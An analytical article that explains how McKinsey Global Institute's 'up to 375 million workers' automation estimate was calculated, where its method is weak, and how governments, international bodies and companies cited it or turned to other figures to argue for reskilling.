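# The use of Susan Lund and McKinsey's "375 million workers" estimate in policy and business

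## What does the 375 million figure measure, and how was it calculated?

The "375 million workers" figure is an estimate of how many people worldwide might have to move into a different kind of occupation by 2030 because of automation. It comes from *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), a report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey & Company, funded by the firm's partners. The figure is for the fastest of three scenarios for the spread of automation. The report's estimate for the middle scenario is 75 million. Governments, international bodies and companies later cited the 375 million figure, mostly to argue that workers need retraining.

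The report lists eight authors: James Manyika, Susan Lund, Michael Chui, Jacques Bughin, Lola Woetzel, Parul Batra, Ryan Ko and Saurabh Sanghvi. Lund, an economist and partner at the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), became one of the report's public explainers, so it is understandable that people sometimes credit the number to her alone as shorthand. She and Chui went through the number in a podcast episode, MGI's *How will automation affect jobs, skills, and wages?*, which had appeared by 25 March 2018, when Job Market Monitor's *Future of work between 75 million and 375 million people* (2018) reposted part of it. In another episode, MGI's *What can history teach us about technology and jobs*, she discussed earlier employment shifts with the Harvard economist Richard Cooper. Citations of the report differ on the month because MGI dated its web page 28 November 2017, but the cover of the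 PDF gives December.

### Displacement and switching

MGI estimated two quantities that are easy to run together. Displacement is the work that machines take over, in full-time equivalent jobs. Two people who each lose half their hours add up to one displaced job, even if both stay employed. Switching is the number of workers who have to leave a shrinking occupational category and find work in another. For each quantity MGI gave three values, one per adoption scenario:

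| Adoption scenario | Displacement by 2030 (million full-time equivalent jobs) | Switching by 2030 (million workers) | Switchers as share of 2030 workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | about 10 | under 10 | 0% |
| Midpoint | 400 | 75 | 3% |
| Fastest | 800 | 375 | 14% |

The percentages are shares of a 2030 workforce of 2,661 million. The world's labour force was already above 3 billion in 2017, and the 2030 figure is probably smaller because MGI modelled only 46 countries.

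People usually quote the estimate as "75 million to 375 million", but 75 million is the midpoint, and the low end is close to zero. An article in Discover correctly tied the two numbers to the midpoint and earliest adoption scenarios, but most readers who see only the range would have no way to know this. Someone who took the middle of the quoted range as a central estimate would get 225 million, three times MGI's own midpoint. The other common mistake is to confuse the number of workers switching occupations with the number of jobs automated, as in CBS News' *375 Million Jobs May Be Automated By 2030, Study Suggests*, a headline for a story about switching.

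MGI gave no probabilities for the three scenarios. Manyika and colleagues write that "the intent of this research is not to forecast" and offer the scenarios as a guide for preparation. So "up to 375 million" should be read as a conditional estimate. About that many workers would need a new occupational category if companies adopt automation at the fastest pace MGI considered and demand for labour follows current trends in spending and investment (the trendline scenario).

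The country figures run from the midpoint to the fastest scenario too:

| Country | Switching, midpoint (million) | Switching, fastest (million) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 12 | 102 |
| United States | 16 | 54 |
| India | 3 | 38 |
| Japan | 11 | 27 |
| Germany | 3 | 12 |

These five countries account for 233 million of the 375 million workers. In the fastest scenario, China has the most workers who may need to switch occupations, but the share of the workforce is higher in rich countries, at up to about a third in the United States and Germany and nearly half in Japan, compared with 12 percent in China. India has roughly three times as many workers as the United States but fewer who may need to switch in either scenario.

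Lund gave two reasons for this pattern in the McKinsey Global Institute podcast. MGI assumed that companies automate only once machines cost no more than the labour they replace, which happens sooner where wages are high. It also projected job growth across virtually all occupations in a fast-growing economy like India's. Both reasons weaken as adoption speeds up. Between the midpoint and the fastest scenario, India's number rises almost thirteenfold and China's more than eightfold, while Japan's rises about two and a half times. The global figure of 375 million therefore depends heavily on how quickly automation reaches countries where labour is still cheap.

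### From activities to jobs

To calculate the figure, MGI first divided about 800 occupations into some 2,000 work activities, such as collecting data or operating a machine in a predictable setting, and judged which of them machines could perform with current or future technology. Few occupations consist entirely of activities that machines can do, but many include some. According to Lund, machines could do at least 30 percent of the activities in 60 percent of jobs.

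The next step was to estimate how quickly automation would spread. A machine that can do a task in a laboratory doesn't affect employment until someone develops it into a product and companies find it worth buying. The three adoption scenarios differ in how long they assume this takes. By 2030, automation replaces almost none of the world's current working hours in the slowest scenario, about 15 percent in the midpoint scenario, and about 30 percent in the fastest.

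MGI converted hours to jobs proportionally, so if machines take over 10 percent of the hours in an occupation, the occupation loses 10 percent of its jobs. Adding up these losses across occupations and countries gives the displacement figures of 400 million at the midpoint and 800 million in the fastest scenario.

Then MGI estimated how many jobs new demand would add. It began with a list of about 20 possible sources of demand and kept the seven it thought most significant, which it called catalysts:

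- rising incomes, with another billion people joining the consuming class
- ageing populations, which need more healthcare
- the development and deployment of technology
- investment in infrastructure
- investment in buildings
- changes in how countries produce and use energy
- the shift of unpaid domestic work, such as childcare and cooking, into the market

The 375 million figure comes from MGI's trendline scenario, which assumes that spending and investment continue roughly as they were. MGI also modelled a "step-up" scenario, in which governments and companies increase investment and more unpaid work becomes paid. The difference matters when people use the figure to argue for public investment, because the figure assumes that this extra investment has not happened.

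Finally, MGI subtracted the losses from the gains for each occupation, sorted the 800 occupations into 58 categories, and looked at which categories grew and which shrank.

### What counts as a switch

The podcast host, Peter Gumbel, asked Lund what it meant to change occupational category. She said that some workers in a shrinking occupation, or set of occupations, will have to move to a growing category. A nurse who changes specialty does not count, because both jobs are in the same category, but a trucker or factory worker who retrains for construction or healthcare does. Lund's other example, customer-interaction jobs such as cashiers and call-service representatives, is slightly inaccurate, because in the report this is one of 11 broader groups rather than one of the 58 categories.

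A small made-up economy shows how the two quantities come apart. The numbers are an illustration and have nothing to do with MGI's data.

| | Jobs at start | Lost to machines | Added by demand | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 100 | 30 | 10 | −20 |
| Category B | 50 | 5 | 40 | +35 |
| Total | 150 | 35 | 50 | +15 |

Displacement is 35, the total number of jobs lost to machines. But ten of the workers who lose jobs in A can take the ten new jobs there, and the five who lose jobs in B can find new ones in B, so only 20 workers have to leave their category. In general, on this reading, the number of switchers is the sum of (losses − gains) over every category in which losses exceed gains. Growing categories add nothing to this number, however many of their jobs machines take over.

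If the losses double and the gains stay the same, Category A loses 60 jobs and gains 10, so 50 people must leave it. Category B loses 10, gains 40 and still grows. Displacement doubles from 35 to 70, while switching rises to two and a half times its earlier level. New jobs in a category offset its first losses, but once losses exceed gains, each further loss forces another worker to switch. The effect is stronger in MGI's results, where displacement doubles between the midpoint and fastest scenarios and switching rises fivefold. The switching estimate is therefore much more sensitive than the displacement estimate to the assumed pace of adoption, and the figure a speaker cites depends heavily on which scenario they pick.

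In the doubled example, 50 people leave A, but B gains only 30 jobs. The count of switchers includes everyone who needs to move, whether or not there is a job for them. MGI treated the availability of jobs as a separate question, and Lund said most countries would have enough work by 2030.

The formula above is a reconstruction, because MGI printed no exact rule in 2017 for turning the net changes in 58 categories into a number of workers. Lund said that the 75 million to 375 million are people in shrinking occupations, "some" of whom will have to move. Taken literally, that would make the figure the whole workforce of the shrinking categories, which in the toy economy would be 100 people instead of 20. The net-loss reading fits better with the caption of MGI's own chart, which refers to up to 375 million workers who may *need* to switch. In a footnote to *生成式AI和美国工作的未来* (2023), a repost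 under a Chinese title of its report on generative AI and American work, MGI later defined job transitions as "jobs in net declining occupations", which is open to the same two readings.

The estimate also depends on the size of the categories. Suppose category A consists of two occupations. One has 60 jobs, loses 28 and gains none. The other has 40 jobs, loses 2 and gains 10. A count by occupation gives 28 switchers and a count by category gives 20. If A and B were a single category, the count would be zero, because the economy as a whole is growing. The same jobs are lost and gained in all three counts. MGI had good reason to group occupations, since a move between two closely related ones is not much of a disruption, but the 375 million figure is partly a result of its choice to use 58 categories. The 2023 footnote acknowledges that even in a category that is growing overall, particular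 occupations can shrink and leave workers looking for new roles.

### Where the method is weak

The proportional link between hours and jobs is the assumption that does the most work, and Lund's own favourite example counts against it. In the 1980s American bank tellers spent much of their time taking in and handing out cash. Cash machines took over that activity. On MGI's rule, the number of tellers should have dropped by about the share of hours that the machines absorbed. For some 20 years it rose. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became so much cheaper to run that banks opened many more of them, and the tellers moved on to selling credit cards and mortgages. (As Lund noted, the number did start to fall once internet banking grew.)

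MGI handled growth separately, through the catalysts, but this only partly addresses the problem. Rising incomes might have added some bank tellers to the projection, but banks opened new branches as a *consequence* of automation, and MGI did not model consequences of that kind. Lund acknowledged that MGI also did not use a dynamic model, so it left out the further jobs created when newly employed people spend their wages. Job losses can have feedback effects too. Displaced workers spend less, for example, and if they compete for the remaining jobs and push wages down, some machines are no longer worth buying. Including the spending effect Lund described would probably lower the number of switchers, at least where the extra jobs are in shrinking categories such as retail.

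MGI also held the mix of occupations within each industry fixed as it stood in 2014, so an industry that grows in the projection adds clerks, cashiers and managers in roughly the proportions it employed then. But the podcast gives many examples of technology changing the work itself. Chui described secretaries who once took dictation and now negotiate schedules and procurement, and software developers whose tools do part of their former work. It is hard to say which way this biases the count of switchers, but it makes 375 million a poor measure of how many people need training. A secretary who has to learn a largely new job under the old title needs upskilling but is not counted. The figure may also include switchers who need little training, because no step of the calculation measures what training they would need. Lund's statement that a switch requires "some level of formal training" is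 a judgement, which is reasonable for a trucker going into healthcare but less obviously so for every move between the 58 categories.

The 375 million figure also excludes wholly new occupations. Chui cited academic research which found that about half of 1 percent of the jobs created each year are of a kind that did not exist before, and he extended this to 8 or 9 percent of jobs by 2030. In MGI's workforce of 2,661 million, that would be well over 200 million jobs. Subtracting them from the 375 million would be a mistake, though. New occupations, such as app developer, give displaced workers more jobs to move into, but they reduce the number who must switch only if they arise within a category that would otherwise decline.

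Many workers will also retire during the 14 years the projection covers, from 2016 to 2030. If 20 jobs disappear from category A while 20 of its older workers retire, nobody has to retrain, but a count based on net job losses would still include 20 switchers. Without a published rule, an outsider can't tell whether MGI allowed for retirements, which could make a large difference in a country with a population as old as Japan's.

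Adoption could be slower or faster than the scenarios assume. Lund said social norms could slow it, noting that airline pilots spend only a small fraction of a flight actually flying, yet every cockpit still has two. She also expected radiologists to remain, even with software that reads X-rays better than the best experts, because someone has to explain the results to the patient. Such norms would pull the number down towards the midpoint or below it, while faster technical progress would push it up. In the same McKinsey Global Institute podcast, Chui said machines could not yet match people at understanding natural language or recognising emotions. The scenarios depend on guesses about when machines would reach those levels. Language models reached them within a few years, and by 2023 the McKinsey Global Institute was listing occupations in which generative AI could significantly accelerate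 automation.

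## How did governments, the World Economic Forum and the OECD use it?

In the best-documented cases, McKinsey's own people brought the 375 million figure to officials. They submitted it to a state inquiry in California, wrote about it in a civil service journal in Singapore, and published it on the World Economic Forum's website. Clear cases of officials picking up the number on their own are much harder to find. Four public bodies that reported on automation between 2018 and 2021 relied mainly on other numbers, although two cited MGI's research and MGI's chairman co-chaired a third.

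### How McKinsey took the figure to officials

The Little Hoover Commission, an independent agency that advises California's governor and legislature, held a hearing on artificial intelligence and the labour force on 25 January 2018. Witnesses included Atkinson (2018), president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. MGI's Michael Chui submitted the executive summary of *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* as his written testimony, so the commissioners had the full range of estimates, the table of scenarios and MGI's statement that it was not forecasting.

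The McKinsey Global Institute also worded the estimate in three different ways within its summary. The opening list of findings says that 75 million to 375 million workers "will need to switch occupational categories", without mentioning how fast automation spreads. A chart gives the same range as the number who "may need to" switch under the midpoint to rapid scenarios. The main text gives only the upper figure, saying that 375 million people "will likely need" to move "in the event of rapid automation adoption". An accurate quotation could therefore leave out either the lower figure or the condition about the speed of automation, and McKinsey's own authors later quoted the estimate both ways.

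The condition survived in Ethos' *Supporting Job Growth and Worker Prosperity in a New Era of Automation* (2018), an article in the journal of Singapore's Civil Service College. Its authors were two McKinsey senior partners: Eoin Daly, who ran the firm's public-sector practice in Asia, and Richard Dobbs, director of the McKinsey Centre for Government. They copied the sentence from the main text almost word for word, so their readers learned that the figure assumed rapid adoption but not that MGI's midpoint was a fifth as large. It introduced a list of advice to governments, which included:

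- retraining workers in mid-career
- turning labour agencies away from policing benefit claims and towards getting people back into work
- collecting real-time data on job openings and on how people cope with changing jobs

The journal is official, but the article shows only that Singapore's civil service gave McKinsey a platform, not that the government adopted the estimate.

In July 2018, Lund and Hazan gave the range again but left out the condition. In *This is how workers can adapt to the age of automation*, an article on the Forum's site, they wrote that 75 million to 375 million people would need to switch occupational categories by 2030 "or become unemployed". The last three words were new. MGI's count of switchers contains no estimate of unemployment, and a worker who doesn't switch might also retire or stop looking for work.

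Lund and her co-author Eric Hazan, a McKinsey senior partner, used the estimate to support a claim that "hundreds of millions of workers" would need access to retraining. At the midpoint, fewer than 100 million workers would switch occupations, so the claim fits only the upper part of the range, unless they also meant workers whose jobs change but who stay in the same occupation.

The Forum published this article with a notice that the views are the author's alone, so it is not a statement by the Forum. The page lists Lund under a later job, as a vice-president of the International Finance Corporation, the private-sector arm of the World Bank Group. Readers today could therefore mistake the article for a World Bank economist's endorsement of McKinsey's number, but Lund was an MGI partner repeating her own estimate when she wrote it.

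By 2020 the number of workers had disappeared. McKinsey's *A government blueprint to adapt the ecosystem to the future of work* says that "up to 14 percent of people globally" may need to change occupations by 2030, and that the share could exceed 30 percent in more advanced economies "with a faster pace of automation". This garbles the 2017 result. The 14 percent is a share of the workforce (14 percent of all people would be more than a billion), and it already assumes the fastest scenario. A reader would naturally take it for a baseline that faster automation would raise.

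In the blueprint, McKinsey also urged governments to speed up automation, arguing that many countries must more than double their productivity growth just to sustain their past economic growth. A national strategy for adopting technology is the first of its four recommendations, ahead of reforms to training and social protection. Arguing that a country should automate quickly and help the workers who lose out is coherent, but it makes the estimate awkward as policy advice. The number of people who must switch depends partly on whether governments take McKinsey's advice, which isn't clear from the phrase "up to 14 percent".

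### What official reports used instead

The Little Hoover Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* came out in November 2018, ten months after the hearing. It is a good test of whether the 375 million figure caught on, because Chui had given it to the commissioners directly. They quoted him on the idea behind it, that the question is "not about mass unemployment but mass redeployment", but the figure doesn't appear in the introduction or the chapter on employment.

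For the United States, the commissioners cited a different McKinsey estimate from 2017, that 39 million jobs would be lost and about 23 percent of workers displaced by 2030. They presented these as two effects, but both figures express the same midpoint estimate of displacement, since 39 million is about 23 percent of a workforce of 170 million. MGI's midpoint estimate for American workers who would need to switch occupations was 16 million. A state agency had good reason to prefer a national figure to a global one, but the switching estimate would have been more relevant to a report that recommends more training.

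The commission's range for California may also come from MGI. It thought AI could affect between 1 million and 11 million jobs in the state, with effects ranging from job losses of 5 percent to changes in up to 60 percent of jobs. MGI had found that machines could do all the activities in fewer than 5 percent of occupations, and about a third of the activities in some 60 percent. If the commission used those findings, it treated shares of occupations as shares of jobs, and a judgement about what machines could technically do as a forecast of job losses.

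The commissioners' criticism of official statistics helps to explain why they turned to a consultancy. MGI already had an estimate for a question that the state's own economists were not equipped to answer. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment ten years ahead, but its model assumes that labour supply and demand stay in balance and does not allow for large long-term changes from smarter machines. California's employment department uses the same software, and it gathers some of its data through voluntary surveys that many technology companies decline to answer.

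The International Labour Organization (ILO) convened the Global Commission on the Future of Work, whose report, *Work for a brighter future* (2019), includes a table of estimates. The commission took only one finding from MGI, about the 5 percent and 60 percent of occupations, and credited it to *A Future That Works* (January 2017). Its bibliography does not include *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, which had been out for more than a year. The commission still made one of the most ambitious training proposals of the period, a universal entitlement to lifelong learning, with paid time off to train.

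British MPs were more sceptical of the whole genre. In the House of Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Automation and the future of work* (2019), they complained that each prominent study set off a wave of reports about people losing their jobs, "with no suggestion of when this will happen or what can be done". (MGI's estimate at least has a date.) They chose not to add another such study, and argued that Britain's problem was too few robots. The estimates in their introduction come from three other sources:

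- the economist Carl Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne, who in 2013 put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation
- the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies, whose figure was 14 percent of jobs in its member states
- Britain's Office for National Statistics, whose figure was 7.4 percent of workers in its own study

The MPs asked the government to identify the sectors and skills most at risk and to draw up a plan for the transition. A global estimate of how many workers may need to change occupations would have been little help with either task.

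McKinsey's closest tie to a government body was with California's Future of Work Commission, which Governor Gavin Newsom set up in May 2019. Its co-chairs were Mary Kay Henry, president of a large trade union, and James Manyika, MGI's chairman and the first-named author of *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*. The commission's *A New Social Compact for Work and Workers* (2021) has a finding on workers in transition that covers much of the same ground as MGI's report: movement from declining to growing occupations, new skills, and pressure on middle wages. But the finding doesn't estimate how many people would have to switch occupations. By then the commissioners had a more immediate problem, because the pandemic had pushed the state's unemployment rate from 3.9 percent in February 2020 to 16.4 percent in April.

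### The Forum's and the OECD's own numbers

The Forum had little need for MGI's estimate because it published its own. Its *Future of Jobs Report 2018*, published two months after Lund and Hazan's article, estimated that a new division of labour between people and machines could displace 75 million jobs by 2022 and create 133 million new roles. The Forum surveyed large companies about the jobs they expected to cut and add over the next four years, then extrapolated the answers to large firms worldwide.

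The Forum's 75 million matches MGI's midpoint for workers switching occupations only by coincidence. The Forum counted lost jobs, so the closer MGI figure is displacement (400 million at the midpoint). Even then, MGI looked at a longer period and at whole economies, while the Forum covered only large firms. The Forum still relies on employers' answers. In its *Workforce strategies*, part of the 2025 jobs report, 85 percent of the employers surveyed expected to upskill their workforce between 2025 and 2030.

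No OECD document is known to cite the 375 million estimate, though the OECD publishes too much to rule one out. The OECD too had its own estimate. In a 2018 study of 32 countries, its researchers found that 14 percent of jobs, held by about 66 million workers, were highly automatable. They used what workers in an international survey reported doing at work to estimate the probability that machines could do each job, and classed a job as highly automatable if that probability was above 70 percent.

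That 14 percent happens to equal the share of the workforce that would need to switch occupations in MGI's fastest scenario, so the two figures are easy to confuse. But the OECD researchers asked only whether machines could do a job. MGI's figure also depends on when companies would adopt the machines, how many new jobs would appear, and whether the workers could find similar work elsewhere, none of which the OECD researchers estimated.

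The ILO also has a number of about the same size as MGI's. The Global Commission's report includes an ILO projection that the world needs 344 million new jobs by 2030, on top of 190 million for people who were already unemployed. The four estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | What it counts | Coverage | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGI: up to 375 million | Workers who need a new occupational category | 46 countries | 2030 | Model of automation and labour demand, fastest adoption |
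| Forum: 75 million lost, 133 million created | Jobs that employers expect to cut and add | Large firms worldwide | 2022 | Survey of employers, extrapolated |
| OECD: 14 percent | Jobs that machines could probably do | 32 countries | None | Tasks that workers reported |
| ILO: 344 million | New jobs the world needs | World | 2030 | Model of employment trends |

None of the other three figures can confirm or refute the 375 million, because they measure different things. A speaker who lists several of them together may seem to have independent sources for one conclusion, but the figures have little in common beyond a general message that work will change a great deal.

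### Did the figure influence policy?

None of the official reports described here contains good evidence that the figure influenced decisions. None mentions a training programme whose planners used it to decide how many places to fund, or an official who gave it as a reason for a decision.

The global figure is also badly suited to planning training programmes. A government plans for its own workers, so it would need MGI's national estimates, which vary by scenario. Germany would have had to choose between planning for 3 million workers switching occupations and planning for 12 million, and it would still not know what the training would cost. A global total is more useful for persuading an audience that the problem is large, as McKinsey did in Singapore and on the World Economic Forum's site.

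When a government cites the number and then proposes retraining, the citation is weak evidence that the number influenced the proposal. The ILO's commission called for a large expansion of lifelong learning without using the 375 million figure, and the British MPs did so after opening their case with quite different estimates. Retraining was already the standard answer to automation, and bodies recommended it whether they started from an estimate of 47 percent, 14 percent or 7.4 percent.

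There is a better case that MGI as an institution had influence. The Little Hoover report included Chui's phrase about redeployment and several of McKinsey's other numbers, and Newsom chose Manyika to help lead a state commission. But officials did not necessarily adopt MGI's agenda. In 2017 MGI's priorities for policy makers were economic growth, better skills, a more fluid labour market and support for people between jobs. Manyika's commission, which included several union leaders, agreed on the need for skills and support, but it also wanted to "rebalance power with employers". Its first goal was to guarantee enough jobs by 2030 for every Californian who wants to work.

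## How did companies use it to argue for reskilling?

McKinsey itself used the 375 million figure more than any other business, putting it at the top of articles that urged executives to invest in training. Other companies announced very large training programmes in 2019 and 2020, but mostly justified them with other estimates. The only corporate pledge known to include the figure involved a non-profit that McKinsey had founded.

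### McKinsey's case to executives

The McKinsey Global Institute opened *Retraining and reskilling workers in the age of automation* with the estimate in January 2018, about two months after first releasing it. The first paragraph gives the figure as "as many as 375 million workers" who may need to switch occupational categories, but omits the midpoint and the assumption of very fast adoption.

Most of the article is about a survey that McKinsey ran in late 2017. More than 1,500 people in business, the public sector and non-profits responded, but the analysis covers only about 300 executives at companies with annual revenue above $100 million. Among them:

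- 66 percent ranked skill gaps caused by automation and digitisation among their top ten priorities, and nearly 30 percent among their top five.
- 62 percent expected to retrain or replace more than a quarter of their workforce by 2023. Only about a third said technology had made them do so in the previous five years.
- 82 percent thought retraining should be at least half of the answer to their skill gaps. In Europe this was 94 percent, and in the United States 62 percent.
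- 16 percent felt "very prepared".

McKinsey also reported that, among executives who already considered skill gaps a top-ten priority, 64 percent of Americans and 59 percent of Europeans wanted companies, not governments, to take the lead. These figures exclude other executives, so they probably overstate how widely business leaders held this view.

The phrase "retrain or replace" is a bigger problem. An executive who planned to dismiss a quarter of the staff and hire new people would give the same answer as one who planned to retrain that quarter. Much of the retraining could also be for people's present jobs, which wouldn't involve switching occupations.

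The global scenario does not by itself justify a company's spending on retraining. If a cashier has to become a nurse, the retailer has little reason to pay for it, because a hospital gets the benefit. McKinsey appealed to productivity to make the case to companies. Sixty-four percent of the executives gave higher employee productivity as the main reason to invest in retraining, and McKinsey called managing the transition well "a competitive imperative". Productivity is a reasonable argument for upskilling, but not for training people who will leave for another employer.

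In *Who Pays for the Reskilling Revolution* (2019), the World Economic Forum estimated that companies could profitably reskill 25 percent of the 1.4 million American workers likely to lose their jobs over the following decade, or 45 percent if the companies worked together. It expected the government to bear 86 percent of the $34 billion total cost. If that is roughly right, the executives who wanted companies to lead were proposing reskilling that would mostly be unprofitable.

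*Beyond hiring*, a McKinsey survey report from January 2020, opens with the estimate that as many as 375 million workers might have to change occupations "to meet companies' needs". In 2017, McKinsey had given automation as the reason. The new wording suits an audience of employers, but it presents workers' need for a new occupation as employers' need for staff.

In that survey, 87 percent of executives and managers said their organisations had skill gaps or expected them within five years. Among those whose organisations were reskilling, nearly seven in ten said the benefit to the business at least matched the cost. That is the respondents' own judgement, and 41 percent of those with current or planned programmes said measuring the business impact was a challenge. The programmes most often taught critical thinking, leadership and data analysis, which are useful in many jobs but don't by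 themselves qualify anyone for a new occupation.

In a 2018 article for Quartz, a business news site, McKinsey gave a fuller version of the estimate, with the midpoint of 75 million as well as the 375 million. The McKinsey author still concluded that reskilling might be the most important task of the next decade, so the argument didn't depend on omitting the lower number. The author also opposed any attempt to slow automation, arguing that automation would generate the money to help workers through the transition.

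### The employers held up as models

In the McKinsey Global Institute podcast, Lund named three companies whose training programmes might be "more of a model for the future". AT&T offered its workforce online courses with the Georgia Institute of Technology in digital skills that the company expected to need. Starbucks and Amazon paid tuition for baristas and warehouse workers who had worked there for a certain time, to prepare them for careers that might be elsewhere. These two programmes are closer to what the 375 million figure describes, since a barista who earns a degree may well leave for another occupation. The Quartz author added SAP, which trained people in-house, and Walmart, which had set up more than 100 "academies" for positions such as customer service manager.

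Lund presented these companies as exceptions. She said that American companies were spending less on training and that government spending on it was falling across the OECD countries. She gave no amounts, and she conceded that the government money might not have been very effective. The decline was still central to her argument because employers were cutting back just as MGI expected the need for training to grow.

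None of this shows that the estimate prompted the programmes. Amazon started its tuition scheme, Career Choice, in 2012, five years before MGI published the figure. When Amazon (2019) announced an expansion, more than 25,000 employees had used Career Choice to train in fields such as nursing and aircraft maintenance.

### What the corporate pledges cited

That expansion was part of a pledge to spend more than $700 million (roughly $7,000 each) upskilling 100,000 American employees, about a third of Amazon's US workforce, by 2025. Amazon based its case on vacancies, citing federal statistics that showed 7.4 million job openings for 6 million unemployed Americans and its own hiring data, which showed a 505 percent increase in data scientists over five years. It didn't use a global estimate of people forced out of shrinking occupations, and one would have added little to this argument.

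The professional services firm PwC promised even more money, $3 billion over four years, mainly to train its 276,000 people. In *Preparing everyone, everywhere, for the digital world*, PwC cited its own research, which found that technology was likely to severely disrupt or eliminate one in three jobs within a decade. It then invited readers to multiply the Forum's $34 billion for American workers by 100 "to take in the rest of the world", which would give $3.4 trillion. PwC gave no reason for choosing 100.

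The Adecco Group (2020), a staffing company, pledged to upskill and reskill 5 million people by 2030 without citing any estimate. Its chief executive said only that automation was strongly affecting the job market and that companies were struggling to recruit.

The pledge that does include the number is Verizon's, from October 2020. The telecoms company committed more than $44 million to free technology training, mostly through Generation, the non-profit that McKinsey founded in 2015. Near the end of its announcement, Verizon stated that, even before the pandemic, "375 million workers of all ages needed to learn new skills by 2030". It gave no source, omitted the estimate's "up to", and presented a possible change of occupation as a definite need for new skills.

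The sentence is part of Generation's standard description of itself, not Verizon's explanation for spending the money. St. Louis Community College included the same sentence when it announced its own course with Generation. McKinsey had already mentioned the number alongside the charity in its *Social Responsibility Report 2018* (2018), writing that 375 million workers "may need to retrain for different occupations". So the figure in Verizon's announcement probably came from Generation, and its appearance there is weak evidence that anyone at Verizon relied on it.

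| Programme | Promise | Estimate cited |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon with Generation, 2020 | $44 million, towards preparing 500,000 people by 2030 | MGI's 375 million, in Generation's description of itself |
| Amazon, 2019 | $700 million for 100,000 employees by 2025 | Federal job statistics and Amazon's hiring data |
| PwC, 2019 | $3 billion over four years | PwC's one in three jobs, the Forum's $34 billion |
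| Adecco, 2020 | 5 million people by 2030 | None |

Companies' promises sometimes change. A later Verizon page gives a goal of training 50,000 people by 2030, a tenth of the original goal, though this may be a misprint.

No annual report or securities filing is known to cite the 375 million estimate, but there are too many filings to be sure. Training companies had good reason to tell investors about a large future need for their products, but at least one used a different number. According to Market Realist's *Pandemic Winner Udemy Files for IPO*, the online course company Udemy cited the Forum's forecast of 97 million new roles by 2025 when it prepared to go public in 2021.

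Other training companies did much the same in their publicity. In 2022 an executive at Coursera, another provider of online courses, wrote of 149 million new digital jobs by 2025 in a post listed under Coursera's *Workforce development*. More recently, Coursera, in a product launch carried by Training Industry, and the education company Pearson have both cited the Forum's 2025 finding that nearly six in ten workers will need "reskilling". On its own page about its training initiative, the Forum says employers expect that share of workers to need *upskilling*, a much less drastic claim. The Forum regularly publishes new numbers, which probably helps explain why training companies prefer them to an estimate from 2017.

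### The Reskilling Revolution

The largest training campaign is the World Economic Forum's Reskilling Revolution, which aims to give 1 billion people better education, skills and work by 2030. The Forum was already using the name in January 2018, when 26 companies backed a drive to reach 10 million people by 2020. According to the Forum's *Global Leaders Join Reskilling Revolution with Push to Provide Skills* (2018), the research behind that drive suggested that 96 percent of workers threatened by technology could find similar or better work with adequate training.

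The billion-person version began at Davos in January 2020, and its founding documents don't use MGI's figure. The launch announcement, the World Economic Forum's *The Reskilling Revolution* (2020), cites an OECD estimate that technology could radically transform 1.1 billion jobs within a decade. *We need a global reskilling revolution* (Zahidi, 2020), by the Forum managing director in charge of the initiative, cites the same estimate. MGI's number would have fit poorly, because even its fastest scenario has only about a third of a billion people switching occupations.

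The OECD estimate doesn't count people who need retraining either, since a person can learn as they go even when their job changes a great deal. But The Adecco Group, a founding partner, wrote in *By 2030 We Will Need To Reskill One Billion People* (2020) that the transformation of those jobs "will require 1 billion people to retrain and reskill".

Progress towards the billion is hard to judge because the Forum keeps changing what it counts. At the launch, it said founding partners had "the capability of reaching" 250 million people, but the numbered pledges in the announcement add up to about 50 million, including 14.5 million training opportunities promised under a separate American government scheme. The Forum's *Reskilling Revolution* (2022) describes the initiative as "on track to support" 100 million people. Its *The Reskilling Revolution* (2023) describes 350 million people as "reached"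 in the headline, but as "being reached" through commitments in the text. As of early 2026, the Forum's *Reskilling Revolution* page gives a figure of 856 million, the number of people that "primarily systems-level commitments" are "expected to reach" by 2030.

This last wording is the clearest, and it describes a forecast. If a government promises to reform its school curriculum, every future pupil could count towards the total. Where the Forum reports how many people have already taken part, the number is much smaller. In January 2026 the World Economic Forum said that its 45 national accelerators, which bring governments and businesses together on skills and education, had supported 14.8 million people. That is less than 2 percent of 856 million, though the figure excludes companies' own efforts.

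People the Forum counts as "supported" have not necessarily been trained. Brazil's accelerator is one of the largest, and by 2025 the Forum counted 3.4 million people as having "successfully enrolled" in its courses, but that count may include people who didn't finish. The initiative could in principle reach its goal of a billion people without any of them changing occupation, the only outcome that would correspond to MGI's estimate. The Forum gives no total for people who have done so.

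Generation comes closer to measuring whether retraining works, because it tracks whether its graduates find jobs. McKinsey reported in its article on retraining that more than 82 percent of them had found jobs and 72 percent were still employed after a year. But Generation began as a youth programme, so many of these graduates were probably starting a first career rather than changing occupations. By October 2020 it had 38,000 graduates, about one for every 10,000 of the 375 million workers in the estimate it was quoting.

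### Did McKinsey have a stake in the number?

McKinsey sells advice on automation and managing a workforce, so it benefits if executives believe that hundreds of millions of people will have to change occupations. Its January 2018 article ends with something close to a sales pitch. McKinsey listed questions executives were asking, such as what return they could expect from retraining compared with hiring, and promised more analysis in the coming months. It said that companies should start with a "granular map" of how technology would change the skills they need, which is the kind of work companies hire consultants to do.

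MGI responds that McKinsey's partners fund its research and that no client commissioned it. This addresses the concern that a software company or training provider paid for a convenient result, but not McKinsey's own interest, because the partners who fund MGI also share in the profits from consulting.

There are reasons not to make too much of this. MGI published a scenario in which almost nobody has to switch, and it said that most countries would have enough work. If it had only wanted to alarm people, it could have promoted its estimate of 800 million displaced jobs instead. (A sceptic could reply that 800 million lost jobs sounds like a problem for governments, whereas 375 million people changing occupations sounds like a problem that training can solve.)

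Other companies also have a commercial interest in training. When PwC (2019) announced its $3 billion programme, it also said that it advises clients on skill gaps and "upskilling programmes". Adecco put General Assembly, a training business it had bought in 2018, in charge of its pledge, so some of the 5 million people may be paying customers. Yet neither company used MGI's number. A commercial interest in training gives a company a reason to cite some large estimate, but the choice of estimate seems to depend more on who produced it, since PwC cited its own work and McKinsey's charity cited McKinsey's.

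McKinsey gains when the number is large, which matters most where outsiders can't check its work. Readers can see that the retraining article gives only the top of the range and correct for that, but they can't check or correct for the unpublished counting rule or the choice of categories. There is no evidence that MGI made those choices to get a bigger number, but readers have to take them on trust.

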